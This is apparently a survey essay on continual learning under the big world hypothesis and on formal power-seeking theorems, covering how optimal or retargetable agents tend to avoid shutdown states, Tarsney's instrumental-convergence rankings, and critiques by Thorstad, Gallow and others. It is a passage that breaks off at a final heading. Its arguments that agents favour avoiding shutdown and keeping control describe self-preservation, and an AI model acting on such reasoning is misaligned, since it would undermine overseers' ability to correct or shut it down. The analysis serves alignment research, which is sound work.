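Learning may need to continue even when nothing in the world changes. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward the big world hypothesis, that the world is far too complex for any agent in it to represent fully. An agent that cannot store a complete solution has to use an approximation and keep adjusting it to the current situation.

An agent with only one bit of memory is in a building with 1,000 rooms, each with two buttons. In each room, one button always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives nothing. The left button gives the reward in half of the rooms. The agent spends 100 steps in a room and then moves to another at random. If it settles on one button forever, it earns an average of 0.5 per step. If it instead repeats its last action until it gets no reward and then switches, it makes at most one mistake per room and half a mistake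 on average, so it earns an average of 0.995 per step.

With 1,000 bits of memory and a number on every door, an agent could learn the right button for each room and then stop learning. The one-bit agent has to keep learning because its memory is too small for the building. However long it continues, it loses 0.005 per step compared with an agent that knows every room.

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, 2025) describes how limits on computation restrict the information an agent can use in its decisions, which can make it worthwhile to keep adapting even in a stationary environment. In most theories of learning, the loss per step disappears as the agent gathers information, but for a computationally limited agent it typically persists. The limited agent must also balance keeping useful old information against making room for new information.

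*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers need artificial environments that reproduce this situation on a small scale. Many existing tests require continual learning by changing the task suddenly and unnaturally, and they do not reflect the idea of a small agent in a much bigger world. In a good simulator, an agent of any finite size would benefit from more capacity and would do worse if it stopped learning. The building fails this requirement because 1,000 bits of memory can store every answer.

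### An agent that is part of its environment

One way to create a big world is to restrict an agent's memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider such restrictions arbitrary and often hard to measure. The restrictions may also limit how much an agent gains from extra capacity. The alternative is to place the agent inside the environment, which is then always larger than the agent.

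Lewandowski and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. At each step, the same rule determines every cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. A suitable pattern of cells can carry out any computation, so one could build an agent as a pattern in a finite region of the grid, with some cells for its input, some for its output and the rest for its memory. They use the grid only to show that such environments exist and do not propose to program an agent in it.

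They prove that if everything outside the agent that affects its memory passes through its input cells, the rest of the grid is a POMDP from the agent's perspective. The usual separation between agent and environment then depends on how the agent's region is connected to its surroundings. The agent's memory is finite because its region is finite, so it cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. AIXI has no such limit, but it is not computable.

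A finite memory alone does not force an agent to keep learning. An agent in a small region of the grid could play the lever machine perfectly for ever with one bit of memory. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore give their agent a special goal, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour given the past behaviour as input. Behaviour includes the agent's actions and observations.

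An agent that always does the same thing has an interactivity near zero, because its future takes few bits to describe with or without its past. An agent that tosses a coin 1,000 times also scores near zero, because describing its future takes about 1,000 bits even if its past is known. An agent that repeats an irregular pattern of 1,000 bits scores almost 1,000, because describing its future takes about 1,000 bits without its past and almost none with it. To do this without help from its surroundings, the agent must store the whole pattern. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can sustain has upper and lower limits that depend on its capacity.

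Kolmogorov complexity is generally not computable, so Lewandowski and colleagues define a practical version. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. One copy of the predictor is frozen in its present state while another keeps learning. The agent's score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. To score well, the agent must behave in ways that it cannot yet predict but can learn to predict. If its predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the score is zero. They conclude that an agent with this goal is always limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning, as a big world simulator requires.

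This conclusion applies to agents that pursue interactivity, and the practical score rewards learning directly. An agent in the same environment with an ordinary goal, such as collecting coins, might not have to learn for ever. Lewandowski and colleagues think that a high score indicates a general ability to adapt, but they call this thesis speculative and philosophical.

In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, so the only source of change was its learning. Agents whose policies were deep networks with ordinary nonlinear units could not sustain their scores, and their actions showed no predictable pattern. Agents with deep linear networks, which lack these units, sustained theirs by producing a slowly changing wave of actions. Making the linear networks deeper raised their scores considerably, and making them wider raised them slightly.

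### Learning after deployment

Developers usually train a reinforcement learning system, fix its policy and then deploy it. AlphaGo, for example, did not learn during its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Behdin and colleagues argue that fixing the policy is a mistake in what they call measurable deployment, where the system cannot achieve an optimal policy with its available resources but continues to receive a reliable reward signal. They do not object to every fixed policy, since a program that has completely solved draughts, for example, would gain nothing from further learning.

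A deployed system may need to keep adapting for four reasons. Its own actions may change its environment, as when a recommendation system influences its users' tastes. The environment may change for other reasons, the system's owners may change its goals, and it may meet situations that did not occur in training. In a simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusted, a fixed policy failed as friction increased, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance.

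One of their commercial examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests changes to computer code and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers train new versions on data about which suggestions programmers accept. Each cycle of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The system made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Another example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a program that learns from completed rides how to match drivers with passengers. Lyft attributed over $30 million in additional annual revenue to the program. These results show that continual learning can work commercially, but not how much of the benefit comes from never stopping rather than from learning from real users at all.

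Javed and Sutton have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, their goal is a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

Many companies already retrain their systems regularly, and Behdin and colleagues accept this as a legitimate learning rule. In the formalism, an agent is only a function from histories to actions, so a system that engineers retrain forever can be a continual learner if the engineers are counted as part of it. Behdin and colleagues, however, want the system itself to decide when and how to change. They expect this to matter most where people do not know enough to make good decisions about retraining, such as in exploring other planets.

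The argument also depends on a trustworthy reward signal. Many instruments may check a robot vacuum cleaner's work in the factory, but in a home it receives only occasional feedback. If one of its sensors deteriorates, continued learning may make its behaviour worse.

Safety is another reason to prefer a fixed policy, because engineers can test it thoroughly before releasing it. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy can become unsafe as the world changes, and that retraining by people also has risks. They add that a system that keeps learning might adapt to new safety rules without starting again, but they do not measure whether continual learning is safer. Because tests before release can only examine the policy that exists at that time, Behdin and colleagues recommend monitoring a learning system throughout its use and keeping another policy ready in case it behaves unexpectedly.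 Before introducing its program worldwide, Lyft ran extensive experiments in which it alternated between matching policies. The program's developers acknowledged that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

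## Which parts of the power-seeking theorems depend on a fixed state set?

Suppose an agent has two buttons. Pressing left takes it to state W. Pressing right takes it into a corridor, where it presses the buttons again to choose among three other states, X, Y and Z. Once it reaches any of these four states, it can never leave. Each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. W, X, Y and Z are equally likely to have the highest reward of the four, so pressing right at the start is best with probability 3/4.

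If W is the state of being switched off, three quarters of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. This is because being switched off is only one of the four states where the agent could end up, not because the agent wants to survive. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of counting into theorems about MDPs with finitely many states.

### POWER

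Turner and colleagues measure the ability to achieve a range of goals by averaging over many reward functions R, each of which gives every state s a number R(s). The POWER of a state is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

where V*(s) is the highest value the agent can obtain from s under R, and the expectation is over reward functions drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

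In the example, the agent cannot leave W, so W has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single reward. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of the corridor approaches 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards. Pressing right therefore seeks more POWER than pressing left.

Turner and colleagues show by example that the action that seeks less POWER can be the best one for most reward functions. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. North-east is still the best first move for two thirds of reward functions, because going north would be a detour for those goals. Turner and colleagues therefore prove separate results about POWER and about which actions are best.

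### Orbits and symmetry

The figure of three quarters depends on the distribution of rewards. If W always had the only reward, left would be best every time. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare the reward functions within an orbit, which is the set of all functions made by rearranging one function's rewards among the states. If the four final states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to arrange them. W has the highest reward in six of these, and X, Y or Z has it in the other 18.

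In their terminology, right tends to be best if, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly favour right as strictly favour left. Each policy gives the agent an option, meaning the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. To prove that right tends to be best, they need a way to swap some pairs of states that turns every option on the left into an option on the right. In the example, swapping W and X is enough, because "always in W" then becomes "always in X". The options being compared must also share no states with the agent's other worthwhile options.

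Under these conditions, an agent that maximises its average reward tends to end up in the larger set of options. If it could stay for ever in any of several states, it therefore tends not to end up in any particular one of them. Designers often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so the best policies for most reward functions avoid it. In Pac-Man, these policies avoid dying immediately, even though most of the reward functions do not resemble the game's score.

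Turner and colleagues also give a version that holds for every discount factor, but it requires the two sides to match step by step. They describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy.

### The proof with histories in place of states

To prove this, suppose a reward function makes left strictly better than right, and we swap the rewards of W and X. The agent can now get in X the reward it used to get in W, so right is worth at least as much as left used to be. Left is now worth only what X used to be, which was less, so the swap reverses the preference. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each version that favours left is matched with a different one that favours right. At least as many versions therefore favour right as favour left.

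Treating each history as a state turns any environment into an MDP, but that MDP lacks much of what this proof relies on.

**Rewards on states.** A reward on a state is the same however the agent got there, but a goal defined on histories can distinguish between routes. Suppose the interaction lasts ten presses and each complete history has an independent random value. The agent can produce 1,024 different sequences of presses, each with its own history, and half of them begin with left. Nothing the agent presses in W has any effect, but the formalism still records the presses, and a goal may value one useless sequence above another. Left is now best half the time instead of a quarter. (The imbalance returns if goals may depend only on the observations.)

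The theorems also depend on the state set being finite, which is why the limit of ten presses matters. With n states, a reward function's orbit contains at most n! versions of it, so one can count those on each side. An endless interaction has infinitely many histories, so an orbit may be infinite. In that case, giving each version on one side its own partner on the other no longer shows which side is larger. Doubling, for example, gives every whole number its own even number, although the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. One could instead choose a probability distribution over goals, but the answer would depend on that choice, and Turner and colleagues used orbits to avoid that dependence.

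The shutdown result counts the cycles in which an agent can stay forever. When histories replace states, there are no such cycles, because the history grows at every step, and even shutdown no longer leads back to itself. A history of length t occurs at most once, so its share of the agent's discounted time is at most (1 − γ)γᵗ, which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. In the limit, every policy's share is zero for every history, which leaves no options to count.

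**Full observation.** Turner and colleagues' policies choose an action for each state, so the agent must be able to see which state it is in. Using histories as states makes this assumption easier to meet, since an agent with enough memory always knows its own history. But a goal about something hidden, such as whether a distant machine is running, must first be converted into an expected reward for each history. If two hidden conditions look the same to the agent, swapping their rewards may not change its behaviour.

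**Known dynamics.** An optimal policy is optimal for the true transition probabilities. Suppose instead that the agent in the corridor doesn't know which exit leads where, and that it reaches X, Y or Z with equal probability whatever it does. Whether right is usually better then depends on the agent's goals. If one final state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, right is still better for three of the four ways to assign the rewards. If three states have 1 and one has 0, left is better for three of the four, because it gives a certain reward of 1 while right gives 2/3 on average.

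Turner and colleagues recognise that an exit the agent doesn't know about gives it little power in practice. They describe a world with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by taking one specific action for each, out of an astronomically large number. An agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find those two. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal instead of the optimal one. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random in this world has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it can reach three of the final states and to 5/6 once it can reach all five.

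AIXI is optimal only under its mixture over environments. A theorem about optimal policies could therefore describe at most the options available under that mixture, which may differ from those in the true environment.

Optimal policies also exist in the history-based setting, under mild conditions, but an agent that still has to learn its environment doesn't follow one from the start. The agent Inq, for example, keeps testing dangerous actions until it is destroyed or can no longer reach the danger. A result that optimal policies avoid shutdown therefore does not apply to such an agent.

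Turner and colleagues state that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite MDPs. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely and leave partial observation and imperfect policies to later work.

### Decision-makers that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function used in training, and produces a decision. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the outcome falls in a set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a relabelling φ such that

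p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

for every θ, where φ·θ is the relabelled parameter. In other words, whenever the procedure favours A, the same change of labels makes it favour B. By the same pairing argument as before, at least as many versions of each parameter favour B as favour A. If n different relabellings work and never produce the same parameter twice, at least n times as many versions favour B. This answers a question that the earlier paper left open, about whether more symmetries imply a stronger tendency. In the example with the corridor, one can swap W with X, Y or Z, which gives a ratio of three to one.

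The simplest example is Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry or he eats an apple. An agent that picks the ending with the highest utility avoids the ghost in two thirds of the ways to assign three different utilities to the endings. An agent that picks an ending at random avoids the ghost with probability two thirds under every assignment. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is also retargetable, but one that always chooses death is not. Even an agent that minimises its utility avoids the ghost in two thirds of the assignments, so the theorem's result comes from the number of outcomes rather than any preference for power.

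The main application is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Turner and Tadepalli consider goals that reward only the image on the screen at step 1,000. An agent can reach far more images by leaving the first room, so an agent that finds the best one leaves under most of these goals. A learning program called DQN never leaves the first room, whatever the rewards, so rewards from other rooms can't retarget it. If the rewards for a key in the first room and a sword elsewhere are swapped, a program that explores better may leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train an agent for many different tasks.

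This shift from optimal policies to training methods also addresses a reservation Turner later expressed. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, he wrote that the earlier theorem relies heavily on the mistaken assumption that a trained agent pursues reward. Reward changes an agent during training, but the resulting agent may have some other goal, or no goal that can be written as a reward function.

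The screen-image goals are close to what is available in a history-based environment, because they use an observation at a fixed time and need no list of the game's states. But the theorem still depends on relabeling a finite list of items, which in this case are the possible images. Turner and Tadepalli say that the theorem does not assume a finite environment, though they do not see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

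The result also depends on whether one relabels actions or observations. Suppose the player will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. There are five possible actions, so if goals reward the first action, most relabelled versions favour one of the other four. If goals reward what happens later, most versions favour climbing down, because survival makes more endings possible. A history records both actions and observations, so the formalism does not determine which to relabel.

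### Decision trees without states

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree. The tree contains choices by the agent and chance events with known probabilities, and every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. The agent has a utility for each outcome and maximises expected utility. Each plan it can follow produces a lottery, which gives a probability for every outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from more lotteries.

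A known history-based environment fits this description if the interaction has a last step, because nothing in the tree has to recur.

Tarsney draws the agent's utilities at random to represent ignorance about its goals. He requires only that exchanging utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely, that no range of assignments is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose the agent chooses between two situations, one of which ranks higher in power. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher situation, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every utility distribution that meets his requirements.

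He examines four ways of ranking situations:

| Situation P gives more power than situation Q if | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| P offers every lottery that Q offers, and others besides (inclusion) | Strict |
| P also leaves room to change any of Q's lotteries slightly in every direction (interiority) | Absolute |
| Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

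Inclusion supports a simple argument for self-preservation. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery. If it could have obtained the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then surviving gives it that option and usually others. Tarsney makes a similar argument for gathering free information, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. Under interiority, every agent with preferences would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain this kind of power.

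Relabelling allows more comparisons but weakens the conclusion. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives three outcomes the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first of the two lotteries available from going down, so going down offers a relabelled copy of that lottery and one more. Yet an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

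Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all situations can be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one, leaving the others at probability 1/3 each, or raise one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing how many outcomes the agent is likely to find good, we can't say which choice is more likely, so neither option counts as more powerful.

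He expects his results to be most useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want this unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or already expected to do very well without it. The results may predict little in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

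If complete histories serve as the outcomes, three of the four rankings can never compare two different actions. An agent that has pressed left can't produce a history that begins with right, so the lotteries available after the two presses share no outcomes and neither set can include the other. Interiority, as Tarsney defines it, requires being able to shift a little probability to any outcome, but each press rules out half of them, even after relabelling. The fourth ranking, inclusion after relabelling, can still compare the actions, but it guarantees no more than weak convergence. The stronger results require treating some histories that begin with different actions as the same outcome, and that takes a list of outcomes that the interface does not provide.

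### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the theorems as mathematics but doubts that they support fears of a catastrophe. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he distinguishes between what would help an agent reach its goals and what the agent is likely to pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. An argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown does not establish this.

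Thorstad raises similar objections to an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which also has a fixed state set. The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each with its own states, and the agent moves resources between them. The agent will strip a region of resources if it gives that region no weight and the move yields a gain elsewhere. Thorstad replies that the designers choose the weights, and that the agent would move resources into the region where people live if the designers gave that region enough weight.

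Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also questions the relevance of orbits, because an agent acts on the goals it has, not on relabelled versions of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to swap the two numbers does not show that he could easily have grown up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of relabelled versions that favour a crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one.

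Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests a partial answer. If developers want a training method that can give an agent many different goals, the relabelled versions are goals that the method could produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not choose among these goals at random, but add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn enough about morality to avoid the worst goals, citing the language model GPT-4o's refusal to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. Such an answer shows that a model can give a moral reason, but not that it would act on that reason when pursuing a goal of its own.

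Another of Thorstad's objections concerns the state set itself. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If ten such states replace W in the corridor example, there are 13 final states, and going left is best for ten thirteenths of the goals instead of a quarter. Either most agents would now choose Dreamland, and the danger has an easy remedy, or an intelligent agent would see that the ten states are much alike and treat them as one. In the second case, he argues, one can't infer much from the original model having only one shutdown state.

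Tarsney wrote partly in response to the 2024 paper, and his inclusion ranking is the best reply to both the Dreamland objection and the objection to orbits, because it doesn't depend on counting goals. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, it is at least as good for every agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals and however finely outcomes are divided. Tarsney does not claim that this makes catastrophe likely, and he leaves open whether real systems' goals will at all resemble randomly generated ones. He notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be a serious concern.

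However, this reply works for self-preservation only if surviving and doing nothing can lead to the same outcomes as being destroyed. If outcomes are complete histories, the two courses of action produce histories that differ from the first step, and an agent may prefer one simply because of that difference.

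## Do most goals defined on histories favour staying in control?

The answer depends on which parts of a history a goal may be based on. These could be all of the agent's observations, only the last one, or the actions as well, regardless of their effects. Each choice gives a different number of goals, even in a very small world.

### A box with an off switch

Suppose an agent operates a box with a screen for three steps. At the first step it presses "stop" or "continue". Stop turns the box off for good and leaves the screen dark, while continue brings up a ready sign. At each of the other two steps the agent presses red or blue, and the screen shows that colour only if the box is still on. The agent knows all this and follows the best plan for its goal.

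An observation-history goal gives a utility to each complete sequence of observations. Stopping allows only one sequence, in which the screen is always dark. Continuing allows four, because the agent chooses two colours in order. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each of the five sequences is equally likely to have the highest utility, so continuing is best with probability 4/5.

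A goal that depends only on the last observation assigns a value to each of three possible observations: dark, red and blue. Continuing lets the agent reach two of them and is best with probability 2/3.

A goal defined on action-observation histories can also depend on the button presses. Pressing red and then blue on a dead box counts as a different outcome from pressing blue and then red, so there are four histories on each side.

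| What the goal may value | Outcomes after stopping | Outcomes after continuing | Chance that continuing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observations | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The last observation | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| All actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

### Ten thousand pixels

Turner and colleagues proved for MDPs that at least half of the relabelled versions of any reward function favour the side with more options. Turner's forum post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* strengthens this to a scaling law. If the larger set of options contains n separate copies of the smaller one, at least n/(n + 1) of the relabelled versions make the larger set optimal.

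In August 2021 Turner extended the law to agents without a state set. He had expected this to be hard, but found that the proof needs only a finite set of lotteries over outcomes, a utility for each outcome, and an agent that maximises expected utility. It doesn't need an MDP, and the outcomes can be complete observation histories.

His example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps control for the other 49 steps, with 10,000 choices at each. Every sequence of choices produces a different series of images, so it can bring about 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories.

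Dying allows only one history. If a goal favours dying, swapping that history's utility with that of any of the 10¹⁹⁶ other histories produces a goal that favours survival. So for every observation-history goal, flipping the second pixel is at least as good as dying under at least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of the relabelled versions.

The same reasoning applies to a partial loss of control. Suppose one first action leaves the agent able to flip only two pixels. It can then produce 2⁴⁹ histories, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. More than 10¹⁸¹ separate copies of that set fit among the histories of an agent with full control, so nearly all relabelled versions favour keeping full control.

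The tendency is much weaker if rewards depend on states. Turner shrinks the image to four pixels, which still leaves a surviving agent about 3 × 10²⁹ observation histories. He then treats the world as an MDP in which the last image stays forever and the agent maximises its average reward, so only the last image matters. He counts 16 possible last images for a living agent and one for a dead agent, which gives a bound of 16/17. (Each step flips exactly one pixel, so only 8 of the 16 images can occur after a fixed number of steps, and the bound should be 8/9 unless the agent may also leave the image unchanged.) The tendency is weaker because there are far fewer last images than sequences of images, just as the box has fewer last screens than sequences of screens.

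Chess programs show a similar tendency, known as the Beal effect. Such a program usually looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach. Even if the scores are random, a program that looks further ahead consistently beats one that looks less far. It tends to choose moves that leave it with many available moves later, because a larger set of reachable positions is more likely to include one with a very high score. Having many moves available is also an advantage in chess.

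### When the actions count too

The tendency in the pixel world disappears when goals are defined on action-observation histories. The history now includes what a dead agent does, so 10,000⁴⁹ histories follow each first action. Turner pairs every history that begins with the first pixel with one that begins with the second and swaps their utilities. This shows that exactly as many relabelled versions of a goal favour the first pixel as favour the second. He concludes that the best behaviour for such a goal would usually look like random twitching.

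This even split relies on the convention that a dead agent still acts. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses a different convention. He draws an agent's desires at random and examines which choices they favour, mostly in what he calls grand-world decisions, where the outcomes record the agent's choices. In one example, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If it can commit to a plan, it will very probably wait on the first day, because every plan but one begins with waiting.

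The corresponding change in the box is to let "stop" end the interaction. That leaves one history after stopping and four after continuing, so the chance returns to 4/5 even though the actions count. Gallow warns that having more choices later is not the same as surviving or acquiring resources, although the two may coincide in particular cases.

Tarsney considers a milder kind of preference about actions, such as an aversion to seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the agent may still be more likely to choose power. The example in the box supports this. We can add to the observation-history goals a liking or a dislike for pressing "continue", equally likely and equally strong. If this preference always settles the choice, continuing is best half the time. If it is weaker, the chance that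 continuing is best lies between 1/2 and 4/5. Action-observation-history goals allow much more than a mild preference, because they can also make it matter greatly which useless button the agent presses after it has stopped.

### What counts as an observation

Turner points out that any action-observation-history goal can be rewritten as an observation-history goal if each observation includes the agent's previous action. For the box, this means adding a small display that always shows the last button pressed, even when the screen is dark. With the display, stopping allows four observation histories instead of one, and the chance that continuing is best falls from 4/5 to 1/2. The display only records the agent's presses and gives it no more control over the main screen.

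Most goals can even favour stopping under a different encoding. Suppose the box has a third button, purple, which produces blue when the box is on, and the small display works only when the box is off. Two presses then give nine observation histories after stopping but still only four after continuing, so continuing is best with probability 4/13. Thorstad's Dreamland reverses the count in the same way, by dividing shutdown into many states.

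Extra detail doesn't change the ratio of options after survival to options after death if it multiplies both by the same factor. Turner observes in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* that his bound stays the same if more precise sensors turn one option after death and n after survival into two and 2n. A reader replied that the ratio changes if detail increases on one side only. Someone who models one part of the world closely and another roughly would find that the familiar part dominates the count. Turner agreed, and described his observation as only the start of a theory.

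The physical world makes the choice of observations even harder. Suppose the laws of nature never allow two different pasts to lead to the same present, and the agent sees everything. Each sequence of actions then produces its own sequence of observations, so the tendency disappears for observation-history goals too. Turner notes that this argument fails if the agent sees only part of the world. For example, every press on a dead box wears its springs a little, but this adds no observation histories unless the agent can see the wear.

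Anyone who claims that most observation-history goals favour staying in control therefore has to justify a particular set of observations. The theorems about MDPs need a similar justification for their set of states.

### Chance and infinite futures

The pixel world contains no chance events. With chance events, the proof needs an additional symmetry, as another reader showed and Turner accepted. Suppose that flipping one pixel also randomly turns on an orange or purple light, while flipping another randomly turns on a red, green or blue one. The first action leads to lotteries over two outcomes and the second to lotteries over three. No relabelling turns one kind into the other, so the scaling law doesn't apply, even if one action leaves the agent far more options.

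Even if the interaction ends as soon as the light comes on, neither action is better for most versions of every goal. If the agent values one of the five lights at 1 and the rest at 0, the three-light action is better for three of the five choices of that light. If it values four lights at 1 and one at 0, the two-light action is better for three of the five choices of the light valued at 0.

The numbers stay the same if the goal may also value actions, because each light already reveals which action the agent took. So the exact balance for action-observation-history goals does not always hold when outcomes depend on chance either. Turner expected to find no interesting tendency in such cases, but did not prove it.

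Gallow gets a more definite result by assuming more about how desires arise. He supposes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent and that each is distributed symmetrically around the same average. If there are only two actions, each is then equally likely to be the better one, however much it leaves to chance. This no longer holds with three or more actions, and if the utilities are normally distributed, the agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance.

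This is because averaging over many outcomes keeps an action's expected utility close to the middle. Its spread is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is about 0.71 for two equally likely lights and 0.58 for three. A wider spread makes an action more likely to be either the best or the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three actions have a 38, 33 and 29 percent chance of being chosen. He doubts that this favours survival, because a new and disruptive agent may leave more to chance if it survives than if it dies.

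Turner's result also requires a fixed last step and finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many options, there may be no best one. He replies that a real mind can consider only finitely many outcomes and plan only a finite distance ahead. The probabilities in his environments always add up to one, whereas AIXI's list of environments includes semimeasures, whose probabilities can add up to less than one. Turner thought the theory could be extended to semimeasures, but he did not do so.

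Even within these limits, the result concerns control over observations and does not directly show that agents seek money or influence over people. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand formally when agents that seek POWER disempower others.

### Are simple goals different?

Relabelling gives every version of a goal equal weight, but most versions are extremely complicated. A goal that assigns an unrelated number to each of 10¹⁹⁶ histories could never be written down. A prior like AIXI's gives a goal of complexity K weight 2^(−K), so almost all the weight goes to goals with short descriptions. When Turner published the extension, a reader asked whether the results would still hold under such a prior.

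One researcher first argued that most goals defined on histories would favour staying in control. For any goal that favours dying, many relabelled versions favour survival, and each seems to need only a slightly longer program, made up of the original goal and an instruction to swap some utilities.

A critic replied that the instruction also has to specify which swap to make. Singling out one of N swaps takes about log₂ N bits, which divides the guaranteed weight of each version by N. In the pixel world, N is 10¹⁹⁶, so this takes about 651 bits. Even if the instruction needs no other bits, the combined guaranteed weight of the 10¹⁹⁶ versions is only about the weight of the single goal they came from.

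A program that searches for suitable swaps must also contain a description of the environment, which the critic estimated at far more than 100 bits. The weight that the argument guarantees to the versions favouring survival is therefore less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original goal's weight. The researcher withdrew the argument, but the critic added that goals favouring survival might still have more weight, since only the proof had failed.

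Turner argued differently about action-observation-history goals. A short program can assign utility 1 if the agent takes a particular action at a given step and history, and 0 otherwise. Reasonably simple programs like this can make any sequence of actions optimal. He therefore expected a simplicity prior to change the numbers for these goals without creating a strong tendency towards survival.

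The exchange did not settle what happens with observation-history goals. In the box, "keep the screen dark" is a very simple goal, but so is "show as much red as possible". To decide between them, we need to know which goals have short descriptions, and we can't learn that by counting the histories on each side.

Designers usually base rewards on a few features, such as points or resources, so in 2022 Turner relabelled the weights on features instead of the utilities of outcomes. This can strengthen the tendency. In one small world, going left leads only to a triangle and going right leads to a circle or a star. If rewards depend only on the shape, at least two thirds of the relabelled versions favour going right. His earlier result, for rewards on individual squares, guaranteed only half.

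It can also remove the guarantee. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates, and the agent can end up at (−1, −1) on the left or (1, 1) on the right. It goes right if the sum of the weights is positive and left if it is negative. Relabelling swaps the weights, which leaves their sum and therefore the agent's choice unchanged. The pairing argument applies only if the relabelled goals are also goals that a designer could specify.

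In May 2023 Turner added a note to the post on histories and to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. He still considered their narrow technical claims correct, but called them "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. As with the MDP theorem, his reason was that trained agents need not pursue reward, and he added that real policies are not optimal. He directed readers instead to his later results with Tadepalli.

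### Which goals reduce to rewards?

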